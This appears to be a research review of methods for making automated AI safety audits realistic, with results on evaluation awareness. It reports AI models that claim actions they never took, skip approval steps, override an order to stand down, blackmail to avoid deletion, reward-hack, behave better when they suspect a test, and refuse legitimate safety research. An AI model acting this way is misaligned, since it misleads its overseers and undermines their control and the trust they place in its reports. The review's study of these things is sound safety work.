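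Stricter matching can also make staging easier to detect. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave an auditor the first message of 50 real coding sessions and had it simulate the rest. When Opus 4.7 compared each simulation with the real session for the same task, the simulations had a win rate of 15%. Their win rate was 22% when each was compared with all 50 real sessions. The judge can focus on flaws in the simulation when the tasks match, whereas some real sessions with different tasks may look odd because of those tasks.

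The comparison should also match the transcripts' length. Kissane and colleagues tried hiding one test transcript among many real ones, but the judge seemed to look for the odd one out and cited its length. They then preferred pairs, which make this shortcut harder, though length can still affect the result if the test transcript is several times longer than the real one. The result also depends on how much of the conversation is compared. In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a prompt-writing tool raised the win rate of the first message from 23% to 47% without making whole transcripts more realistic.

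An investigator who stages an angry complaint to the furniture shop should compare it with real complaints of similar length, including abusive ones. Suitable real transcripts may not exist for a scenario in which an AI could sabotage a laboratory's research. In that case, the investigator can't tell from a low win rate whether the simulation is poor or the judge is reacting to a situation that would be unexpected in deployment.

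### What a sound measurement needs

The judge should see every pair in both orders. Randomizing the order also removes position bias on average, but using both orders shows how many verdicts depend on the order. The transcript layout should stay fixed too. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that moving the system prompt from after the conversation to before it changed the win rates, especially for Opus 4.7, but not which method looked better overall.

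The real transcripts should match the test in subject, length and stakes, and include unusual and harmful conversations if the test does. Having the judge compare these transcripts with one another shows the win rate of a genuine conversation of each kind.

Several judges are necessary because a high win rate may only mean that the judge is weak. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed dramatically in how well they recognized the same test transcripts as tests. At least one judge should be as capable as the target if the question is whether the target could recognize the test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had models from three developers judge every transcript, although it measured spoken suspicion and behavior rather than win rates.

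At least one judge should have played no part in making the transcripts more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target model both to improve the auditor's messages and to judge the results, so the auditor could have learned to satisfy that model's particular preferences. To check for this, they had GPT-5.5 judge the coding transcripts made for Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Opus 4.8 judge those made for GPT-5.5. The improvements remained, but their size and the ranking of some methods changed.

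The real transcripts used for selection should be separate from those used for the final measurement. Ahlqvist and colleagues picked the most realistic of several versions of a test. When they scored it on the same comparisons they had used to pick it, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 25.8%. When they used separate comparisons for selection and scoring, it was 17.6%. For Opus 4.8, the same change lowered the win rate from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for ordinary audits.

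These precautions depend on the judge trying to find the test. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary of the research by Ahlqvist's team, warns that future models might deliberately do badly on this task. A model that guessed at random would produce a win rate of 50% even if the test were obvious, so the judges should include models other than the target.

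## Filtering and grounding what an automated auditor says

Because an auditor invents almost everything the target model reads, a mistake anywhere can show the target that it is being tested. Researchers have tried to prevent such mistakes by checking the auditor's turns before the target receives them, and by giving the auditor real prompts, code or conversations to work from.

### How the filter works

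Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a human-likeness filter to the auditing tool. After the auditor drafts a turn, a classifier (a language model with written instructions) checks whether the turn could plausibly occur in real use. If not, the auditor has to rewrite it before the target receives anything. The target never receives the rejected drafts, so they can't make it suspicious later.

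Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to the *Approvals* page of Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, the filter checks the auditor's system prompts, user messages and tool results. A model scores each one from 0 to 1, and by default, those scoring 0.6 or higher go through. If the score is lower, the auditor receives an explanation of what revealed the test and how to fix it, then tries again. If the scoring model fails to return a valid score, the draft goes through unchecked.

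The filter is off by default, with `realism_filter` set to False, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Setting it to True applies the threshold of 0.6, and a researcher can enter a different number instead. Two studies that used Petri may therefore differ in whether they filtered anything.

The scoring model receives the conversation so far, the target's tools, the proposed draft and the seed instruction, which is the researcher's description of the scenario. Meridian Labs lists signs of a test, such as placeholder names like John Doe, suspiciously round numbers, and system prompts that lack the boilerplate and odd formatting of real ones. Some of these signs have low surprisal. "John Doe", for example, is easier to predict than most customers' names, so a fluency penalty would favor it.

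The auditor model also does the scoring unless the researcher chooses another model. An auditor that overuses the word "curious" may not mark the word down when it scores its own drafts, which is a good reason to choose a different model. The threshold of 0.6 can also be stricter with one scoring model than with another, because two models can give the same draft different scores. As with a perplexity limit, an investigator could run turns from real conversations through the filter to see how many it rejects.

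A single bad turn can reveal a test, so the filter has to catch nearly every one. If an auditor drafts ten revealing turns in one audit and the filter catches each with 80% probability, the chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, assuming the misses are independent.

### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

A filter that removed every sign of a test would often remove the test as well. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the furniture shop's assistant would give a customer someone else's home address. The request for the address may make the target suspicious, but the investigator can't run the test without it. A filter could still remove signs that the test doesn't need, such as a customer named John Doe or a sofa that costs exactly $1,000.

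Anthropic based its filter on Souly and colleagues' distinction between awareness caused by the task and awareness caused by the environment. Task cues include unusual authority, access to sensitive information and contradictory goals, and many of Petri's scenarios depend on them. Environment cues include implausible user behavior, inconsistent tool results and obviously planted opportunities to misbehave. The filter is supposed to remove only the environment cues, so the scoring model needs the seed instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary is often unclear and that the filter sometimes rejects too much or too little.

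There is also a statistical reason not to filter out task cues, which would make the target just as suspicious if it received the same request in deployment. A test without environment cues could therefore still measure q(K), the chance of a bad response to requests of kind K, even if the target suspected a test. Environment cues would be absent in deployment, so they can distort the estimate of q(K). An unusual task mainly suggests that P(K), the share of real queries that are of kind K, is small.

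This argument holds only if the task remains unusual. Souly and colleagues note that many of the risks they study arise in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. If models later do such work every day, they may stop finding it suspicious, and the earlier tests may no longer predict their behavior.

### The test on ten models

Anthropic tested the filter together with rewritten scenarios. The researchers added specific names, places and background to Petri's seed instructions, because auditors often filled gaps with implausible details. They also removed wording that implied a lack of oversight, and they made opportunities to misbehave less obvious and moved them later in the conversation.

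The audits covered 10 target models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors. Evaluation awareness fell for most targets, especially recent Claude models. The table gives the median relative drop for Claude models and the rate that would result from each drop if the initial rate were 40%.

| Change | Median drop | A rate of 40% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios | 21.7% | 31% |
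| Realism filter | 37.2% | 25% |
| Both | 47.3% | 21% |

If the filter removed the same proportion of suspicion from old and rewritten scenarios, the two changes together would produce a drop of about 51%. Medians across models don't combine exactly, but the observed drop of 47.3% is close enough to suggest that the changes mostly removed different cues.

These figures cover only suspicion that the target stated. Anthropic's researchers also used this measure to guide their revisions, so the revisions may have reduced remarks about tests more than recognition of them. The researchers expect unspoken recognition to fall too, but say they have no concrete evidence of how much.

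The same problem affects methods that respond to the target's suspicion after it appears. Kissane and colleagues told an auditor to look for remarks by the target about being tested, roll the conversation back and rewrite the message that prompted the remark. The final conversations contained fewer such remarks, but the researchers abandoned the approach. This kind of procedure can reduce the remarks by finding a version in which the target recognizes the test but doesn't mention it.

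In Anthropic's test, rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several took drastic, unrequested actions less often, especially with both changes in place. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some targets had missed or ignored the opportunities for such actions, which now came later and among more ordinary material.

Suppose a target notices an unprotected file in 80% of audits and misuses it in a quarter of those, so it misuses the file in 20% of audits overall. If the rewritten scenario makes the file harder to find and the target notices it only 40% of the time, the overall rate falls to 10%, even though the target is just as willing to misuse a file it notices. An investigator can check whether the target opened the file to tell if it noticed the file less often or was less willing to misuse it. But if such files are equally hard to find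 in deployment, 10% is the better forecast of the misuse rate there.

### User messages from a generator

After a filter rejects a draft, the auditor still has to write a better one. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to supply realistic messages directly, using the generators that turn a description into a WildChat-style prompt. They had fine-tuned two base models for this and prompted a third, Llama 3.1 405B, with many examples instead.

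All three wrote more convincing messages than the chat model Claude Haiku 4.5, even when Haiku had also received many examples. This is probably because Haiku's training as an assistant gives it a recognizable style that examples don't fully remove.

The researchers then gave a Petri auditor access to the Llama generator. The auditor described the message it wanted, received several versions and chose one to send. In 50 audits for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this access made the first message more realistic, but not the transcript as a whole.

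The judge's explanations suggest why. With the generator, the judge criticized unrealistic user behavior in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but it cited the harmful subject and the neat progression of the story about as often as before. The generator could make a message sound like a person in distress, but the auditor still decided what that person would reveal next and when the conversation would escalate.

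A filter that scores one draft at a time may have the same weakness. Each message can be a plausible reply to the previous one while the whole conversation moves too neatly toward the behavior under test. The scoring model receives the earlier turns, so it could detect this pattern, but by then the target has already seen most of the conversation. An auditor could instead base the order of events on a real conversation.

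Giving the auditor real messages to read is simpler, but it helped less. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of messages from WildChat users in unusual or vulnerable situations and told it to use them for inspiration. The win rate did not rise substantially, even when the judge compared only the first messages.

### Real system prompts, tools and code

Grounding worked better in coding audits, where the auditor can copy real material instead of imitating a person. Kissane and colleagues assembled a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, indexed by common situation. The auditor could browse it and copy or adapt what it found.

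The library was tested on five scenarios designed to elicit reward hacking, here meaning cheating on a programming task instead of solving it. The target had to fix a real bug and make a test pass without changing the test, but the test contained a condition that no correct program could meet. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. Over 50 audits per condition, the library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% and did better than Petri's filter. Providing only system prompts and tools, without codebases, also gave a substantial improvement.

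The researchers analyzed the judge's explanations for one scenario to find out what had changed. With real material, the judge was much less likely to call the test transcript "too clean", and it cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. However, it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a large real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of than a small invented one.

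The library included material that closely matched the scenarios, such as a real Matplotlib bug for a plotting task. With less relevant codebases, the win rate was only slightly lower, although the auditor more often ignored them and invented its own. The library also made three ordinary programming tasks look more realistic, whether the auditor was Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on one auditor or on scenarios about cheating.

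Newer targets may be harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a win rate of 0.1% for ordinary Petri in coding audits of GPT-5.5, which also acted as the judge. Neither the filter nor the library raised it above 1%. The study used different scenarios and real transcripts, so the gap between 1% and 32.8% can't be attributed to the newer model alone. In some tests, the study found larger gains from critique refinement, in which the target model helps revise the auditor's turns, and from DISH, which runs the target inside a real coding agent's software.

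### Whether more realistic audits change the result

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking when they added the library. Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large. They call this evidence preliminary and suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

A moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. With 50 audits per condition and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for a difference is about 20 percentage points. The auditor was also told to try other wordings if the target behaved well and to stop once the target cheated, so it may succeed in both conditions even if the target needs more persuasion in one of them. The judge still recognized most of the tests (the win rate was 32.8%), so the target may have too.

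In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and did find a change. They gave the auditor one real codebase, a tool for checking database scripts, and had three judge models score reward hacking from 1 to 10. The table gives the average score over 20 audits per condition.

| Auditor | Target | No codebase | Real codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
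| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The scores fell sharply with Grok 4.5 as the auditor. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they were already too low for a codebase to reduce them much further. The researchers found no consistent effect of the codebase on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

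Slater and colleagues then ran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios with the original library. Their own judges gave lower reward-hacking scores with the library for three of the four pairs of models. The original yes-or-no grader also found less reward hacking with the library, but the difference was not significant. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the coarser scale, which can't register a change from serious to mild cheating. The original grader also doesn't count cheating that follows pressure or permission from the simulated user, so it may have measured something different from the new judges. Either way, the earlier finding of no significant change doesn't show that realism has no effect.

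The reason the scores fell is less clear. Targets may take shortcuts more readily in a toy project than in a real one, or the codebase may have limited the auditor to situations with less incentive to cheat. The judges' realism ratings rose most for the two pairs with Grok 4.5 as the auditor, which fits the first explanation, but the judges agreed only weakly on realism. The second explanation is plausible because, in another of the study's experiments, giving the auditor only the abstract of a paper on reward hacking raised the scores considerably. What the auditor reads can therefore change the scores without making the test more realistic.

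To separate these explanations, an investigator could keep the auditor's plan fixed and change only the code that the target receives. If the target still cheated less in the real codebase, the auditor's choice of situation couldn't be the reason.

### When the scenario is the problem

An implausible situation remains implausible even when the code in it is real. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which a model learns that a newer version is about to replace it and can edit the script that will shut it down. The target model was Claude Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.5 compared the transcripts with a mixture of coding sessions and unusual or harmful WildChat conversations.

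In the original version, the target worked through a queue of simple tasks before the shutdown notice appeared. Even with the library, the win rate was close to 0%. The researchers then rewrote the scenario around a multi-step machine learning project, in which the target made real progress before the notice arrived at the end of an ordinary tool result. This raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it to 19.3%.

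Rewriting helped much more than real material did, which supports the view that the task was revealing that this was a test. But without real shutdown attempts for comparison, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the staging.

The auditor's instructions can also add task cues that the researcher didn't intend. Souly and colleagues initially told their auditor to look for sabotage and to convince the target that the task was against its interests. The auditor sometimes turned an assignment to improve a model's mathematics into one to train a model to do students' homework. Some targets refused to help, though they might have accepted the original assignment. Removing the pressure from the instructions lowered Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate but slightly raised the rate for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

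### Rebuilding a coding agent's surroundings

In the case study that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2026, Souly and colleagues gave the auditor fewer choices. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to reconstruct its tools and how it manages long conversations. Their scaffold, the software around the target, provides a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results, but it can't invent a suspiciously convenient tool.

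This scaffold produced the staged coding sessions that models could barely tell from real ones. That comparison may be flawed, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the replies in the staged sessions it judged. A judge might find its own style more natural, which could help explain why most models did worse than chance. Kissane and colleagues found some evidence against this when they used Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 as both targets and judges. The choice of target made no notable difference, though they tested only one scenario with ten audits per target.

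In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 rated the scaffold's sessions as less test-like than the original Petri's 74% of the time. All the tested models also voiced less suspicion with the scaffold. Since they still recognized these scenarios as tests, the scaffold seems to have removed many of the environment cues and left the task cues in place, as intended.

Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the staged scenarios, and Souly and colleagues also saw it refuse twice when the institute's staff asked for help with their actual research. One of those requests was to format descriptions of the scenarios for the report. Two incidents can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the refusals weren't merely a reaction to the staging.

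### Continuing a real session

The auditor has even less to invent when it continues a real conversation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) take a real coding session from a public collection and cut it off at the end of a turn. The auditor then continues in the user's tone for at most three exchanges, steering toward a chosen situation. In one scenario, the server rejects the target's password or access key during a code upload, and a nearby file contains a colleague's working one. A judge reads the whole session but scores only what the target does after the cut.

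Lim and Neo measured the realism win rate for 90 audits that continued ten real sessions. These audits won 42% of their comparisons with other real sessions, nearly matching the 43% won by the complete originals, which are the appropriate standard here. Audits that the same auditor built from scratch won 29%.

However, much of what the judge read was real. The choice of original session accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates, so the result is weak evidence about whether the auditor's own turns look genuine. A stricter test would show the judge the same opening twice, once with the real continuation and once with the staged one. This objection matters less for evaluation awareness, because the target also reads the real opening.

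The targets rarely voiced suspicion. Five of the 900 audits contained a remark that a scanner classified as unsure, and none contained a definite claim that the session was a test. The rate for the real sessions was 1 in 100. Some of the remarks were about details the auditor had made up. For example, Kimi K3 wondered whether a locked file was part of a test and noted that an invented identifier looked fake.

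A real opening also doesn't make the auditor's addition common. The session about uploading code may be typical, but it may be very rare for a password or key to be rejected when a colleague's working one is nearby. A developer would have to count such cases in its own logs to find out.

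## What realism costs in success rate

A naturalness constraint usually changes a search's success rate. The drop in success rate is the rate without the constraint minus the rate with it, when both searches use the same compute, target model, behavior and judge. The drop is negative if the constraint raises the rate.

Searches with and without a constraint have to be compared at equal compute because a constraint usually increases the compute each attempt needs. This matters most when researchers report the share of target behaviors that a search elicits at least once. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, 25 attempts elicit a behavior 79% of the time. If the constraint doubles the compute per attempt, the same total compute allows only 12 attempts, and the figure falls to 52%.

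### Counting usable findings

Suppose an investigator runs 1,000 unconstrained attempts and 400 succeed. A human-likeness filter then accepts 3% of the successful inputs, which leaves 12 usable findings. In a second run, the investigator applies the filter during the search. Only 60 of 1,000 attempts succeed, but all 60 successful inputs pass the filter.

| | Filter after the search | Filter inside the search |
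|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 400 | 60 |
| Success rate | 40% | 6% |
| Usable findings | 12 | 60 |

Requiring natural prompts lowers the success rate by 34 percentage points but gives the investigator five times as many usable findings, so someone who compared only the success rates would choose the wrong search. The gap was even larger for the random token swaps that Boreiko and colleagues tested under a perplexity limit.

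The fivefold advantage holds only if both kinds of attempt use the same amount of compute. If the filter makes each constrained attempt use five times as much, the constrained search can make only 200 attempts with the same total compute and finds 12 usable inputs, as many as the unconstrained search.

The advantage also depends on whether inputs that pass the filter are natural. A search that includes the filter may find inputs that exploit the filter's weaknesses, as some searches did with fluency penalties. If people read the 60 inputs and rejected 48, the advantage would be gone. They would probably reject a smaller share of the 12 inputs from the unconstrained run, because that search didn't include the filter.

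### Why the rate changes

A naturalness constraint can lower the success rate by excluding inputs that work. If a model shows a behavior only in response to gibberish, a search limited to fluent prompts will fail however long it runs. This loss matters little to an investigator who wants to know what ordinary users will encounter.

The permitted inputs may also be harder to find. For example, a strong fluency penalty can keep a token-by-token search from getting from "snowman" to "rainbow". This loss matters because users may send the prompts that the search missed. The investigator can estimate it by giving the constrained search more compute or a better starting text and measuring how far the success rate recovers. The rest of the loss could have either cause, since a failed search doesn't prove that no permitted input works.

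A more realistic audit scenario can make the opportunity to misbehave less obvious, as happened when Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios. But a target that doesn't suspect a test may behave differently once it notices the opportunity, which can raise the success rate.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose a target notices an unprotected file in 50% of audits and misuses it in 40% of those, or 20% of all audits. In a more realistic version, it notices the file in 30% of audits and misuses it in 60% of those, or 18% of all audits. The success rate barely changes, although the target is much more likely to misuse a file it notices. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change for reward hacking, but that result could hide two opposite effects.

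### Revising every turn

Ahlqvist and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what realism changes in an audit. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next turn, a separate instance of the target model explains how to make the draft look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Another instance of the target then picks whichever version looks more like deployment, and that version enters the next round. Unlike Petri's filter, critique refinement puts every turn through a fixed number of rounds, even if the first draft already looks real.

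The auditor can also start several loops from different drafts and hold a knockout tournament between the winners. The main experiments used four loops of two rounds each, so a single turn took 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons, instead of the one draft an ordinary audit needs.

The researchers ran 149 of Petri's scenarios on four target models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and at most 30 turns per audit. They removed the auditor's ability to roll back the conversation, so each audit produced a single transcript. The target model compared these transcripts with 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how concerning the target's behavior was.

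| Target | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The win rate roughly tripled for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and rose by an even larger factor for GPT-5.5, which started very low. But all four rates stayed well below 50%, so the targets could still pick out most of the audits when shown them next to real transcripts.

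The targets also voiced less suspicion. The human rater gave the refined audits lower suspicion scores than the ordinary ones in 31 of 52 matched comparisons and higher scores in 4. The rater usually didn't know which kind of audit a transcript came from.

Extra rounds of revision helped much more than extra drafts. On 50 scenarios with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds in a single loop raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely raised it. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each critique points to a flaw the auditor can remove, so the corrections add up, whereas separate drafts don't build on one another.

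With more rounds, however, the auditor followed the researcher's scenario less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge's rating of how closely it followed the scenario fell from 0.89 to 0.79 over those 16 rounds. For GPT-5.5, the rating fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with only two rounds and four loops.

The researchers traced GPT-5.5's larger drop to its critiques. In ten scenarios where the problem was common, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the target, the critic or the model that chose between versions. The auditor returned to the scenario only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques mentioned the scenario's specific goal, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's.

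If an audit drifts from its scenario, it no longer tests the same behavior, so a change in the success rate is weak evidence of how much realism lowers it. But the drift doesn't explain the higher win rates, because they also rose on the scenarios that the auditor followed about as closely as before.

### What the refined audits elicited

Ratings of concerning behavior changed fairly little. GPT-5.5's average fell by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings measure severity, so the average can change even if the share of audits with any misbehavior stays the same.

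Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the refined audits of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 built up more slowly, contained more detail and put less pressure on the target than the ordinary ones. They were also longer. The share that used all 30 turns rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. A longer audit gives the target more chances to misbehave, whether or not it suspects a test.

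Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with requests that looked legitimate. The number of its transcripts rated 5 or higher for this behavior rose from 4 to 19. In the ordinary version of a nutrition scenario, the user listed a dozen myths and insulted the model, and the model corrected every myth. In the refined version, the user objected once that something felt unfair, and the model dropped the most likely explanation. It may have given in because it no longer suspected a test, or because the user was more sympathetic.

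In another scenario, the target was the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. The ordinary system prompt made this explicit, and every target refused to help. The refined prompt read like the instructions for any online shop, and Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers, then objected one turn later. The revisions had made both the harm and the test harder to recognize.

Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't. For example, it told a company director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. In some refined audits, it also skipped an approval step. The ordinary system prompts for those scenarios didn't include that step, so the added realism had given the model a new rule to break.

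The two judges' ratings differed most on cases where Opus 4.8 followed the user over the system prompt. In the refined audits, Opus 5 never rated this behavior above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 transcripts a rating of 5 or higher. The measured drop in success rate from requiring realism can therefore depend heavily on the judge.

GPT-5.5's score fell mainly because it took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. In one scenario, it monitored emissions at a power station and could alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, a director told it to stand down, and it then learned that the company would submit false figures within an hour. It overrode the order and sent an alert. The refined audit included neither the order nor an imminent false report, and GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the remaining decision to management.

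The situation that provoked GPT-5.5 never arose, so that result doesn't show that the model behaves better when it suspects nothing. The refined audit of Sonnet 4.6 in the same scenario did build to a crisis, and the model alerted the regulator. Each model's critiques had shaped its own version of the test, so the two didn't face the same choice.

### The same compute spent on more branches

An investigator could use the extra compute to let the auditor try more approaches instead of using it to revise every turn. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by allowing rollbacks again and raising the turn limit from 30 to 235. The typical audit then contained eight branches (alternative versions of the conversation) for Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. The researchers scored each branch separately.

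The branch with the most concerning behavior scored higher than the refined audit for all three targets, but it was much less realistic on average. Even the most realistic branch, chosen and scored on separate sets of real transcripts, had a lower win rate than the refined audit.

| Target | Ordinary audit | Most realistic branch | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
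| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

The comparison of concerning behavior gives the longer audit several attempts and the refined audit only one, which is a fair way to measure what a fixed budget can find. But the longer audit's higher score doesn't mean that the target is more likely to misbehave in any particular branch. If a target misbehaves in 10% of branches, at least one of eight independent branches will show the behavior 57% of the time.

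Many of the later branches had also left the scenario. The rating for how closely the auditor followed it fell from at least 0.85 in the first branch to about 0.5 or less from the fourth branch on. Among branches that stayed close to the scenario, the most concerning one for Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the refined audit's 0.35. Branches selected this way still scored well above ordinary audits for Opus 4.8 (0.28 against 0.13) and GPT-5.5 (0.37 against 0.25).

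The longer audits and the refined ones were only approximately matched in compute. The longer audits used 59% to 81% as much compute as the refined ones actually did, but the researchers estimate that this was 10% to 30% more than the refined audits would have needed if the software had reused earlier computations efficiently. The selected branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary transcripts, which may have lowered their win rates.

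Ahlqvist and colleagues conclude that more branches are better for finding as much misbehavior as possible in current models, which they think rarely adjust their behavior to a test. For a model that might do so, they favor critique refinement. This seems right, but an investigator can use both methods in one project. A low-compute search with many branches can show which behaviors are worth testing, and refined audits can then test whether those behaviors also occur in more realistic situations.

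Critique refinement lets the target help write its own test, a weakness that extra branches don't share. A misaligned model could use its critiques to leave a signal that another instance would recognize. The researchers saw no sign of this but didn't investigate it in detail.

### Running the target in real software

For coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues also built DISH, which Anthropic describes as an add-on to Petri 3.0. DISH runs the target inside a coding agent's real software, which earlier scaffolds imitated, and intercepts its messages. The target receives the real system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, while the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

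The researchers tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each.

| Target | Ordinary audits | DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

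DISH alone hardly changed how often the targets voiced suspicion. Adding critique refinement lowered Opus 4.7's suspicion score from 0.31 to 0.01.

Elicitation worked about as well with DISH as without it. Scores for concerning behavior rose slightly for most targets, with the largest increase for Gemini 3.5 Flash (from 0.31 to 0.41), and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With only 24 versions of the scenarios, changes this small could be due to chance.

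When the auditor restaged ordinary tasks from real coding sessions, critique refinement improved the win rate for all four targets tested and DISH improved it for three, but combining the two methods often did no better than using the stronger one alone. With the best single method, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, even though the tasks were real.

### When the target does not suspect a test

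In all these audits, the scenario changed along with the target's suspicion. To measure the effect of suspicion alone, researchers need to change it without changing the scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an attempt to do this by altering the model's internal activations. (Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with additional safeguards.)

Mythos 5 sometimes reasons openly about tests. In one scenario, software was about to dispense warfarin at ten times the normal dose. The model called this a "classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behavior would be.

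Anthropic's researchers identified directions in the model's activations by comparing prompts that involved testing or monitoring with similar prompts that didn't. They then weakened those directions during audits of 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often voiced suspicion in them. This modestly increased several kinds of misbehavior, in line with results from earlier models.

Only one of the three directions, derived from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when watched, had a clear effect on both suspicion and misbehavior. Weakening it reduced the model's stated suspicion and increased misbehavior, especially accepting permission it couldn't verify and bypassing approval steps. Weakening a second direction increased misbehavior without significantly reducing suspicion, and weakening the third had no clear effect on either.

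The researchers also weakened five unrelated directions, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and leaving. These changes affected misbehavior about as much as the one that worked, or less. Some of the increase in misbehavior may therefore come from disturbing the model, whichever direction is weakened. Anthropic also warns that the directions for evaluation awareness may affect other things too. One, for example, may make the model friendlier and more conversational.

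Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports a similar pattern from work at Apollo Research. Removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behavior, and adding it reduced that behavior.

The evidence on Gemini looks different. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* tested Gemini in three public environments. The model can falsify records to meet a target in the first, cheat at guessing a number in the second, and blackmail an employee to avoid deletion in the third. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded whether Gemini had recognized the situation as artificial and what it took the situation to be.

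Gemini misbehaved almost as often when it clearly recognized an artificial situation as it did overall. The average hid large differences:

| What Gemini took the situation to be | Misbehavior compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap | lower |
| A safety test | lower |
| A puzzle or test of ability | higher |
| A simulation or role-play | higher |

Gemini sometimes combined these interpretations. In one run, it identified an ethics test, then falsified the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle".

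These results are more consistent with Anthropic's than they first seem, because in both, a model that suspects a safety test tends to behave better. Gemini's overall rate stays high because Gemini often mistakes a test for something else.

The designs also support different conclusions. Anthropic changed the model's activations and kept the scenarios fixed, so it can make a causal claim about the change, though not necessarily about suspicion itself. Google DeepMind sorted existing runs by what the model wrote in its reasoning, and says this provides no direct evidence of cause. A number-guessing task both looks like a puzzle and invites cheating, so the task may explain some of the association between reasoning and behavior. Both sets of scenarios were also unusual, because Anthropic favored scenarios that made its model suspicious and Google DeepMind chose environments in which Gemini's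 behavior was striking.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) looked for the same distinction in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The researchers sampled 500 replies to each of 55 safety-test prompts that had made the model especially suspicious, with and without changes to its activations. They separated replies in which the model thought its abilities were being tested from those in which it suspected a safety test. The model was more likely to comply with the request when it thought its abilities were being tested, which fits the pattern in Gemini.

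David Lindner and colleagues (2026) also studied Gemini, using an auditing tool called Gram. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that sabotage in that study fell to near zero when the environments were more realistic and the model received fewer nudges to misbehave. Because the two changes were combined, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the model being less aware that it was being tested. Fewer nudges could have produced much of the drop even if the model still recognized every test.

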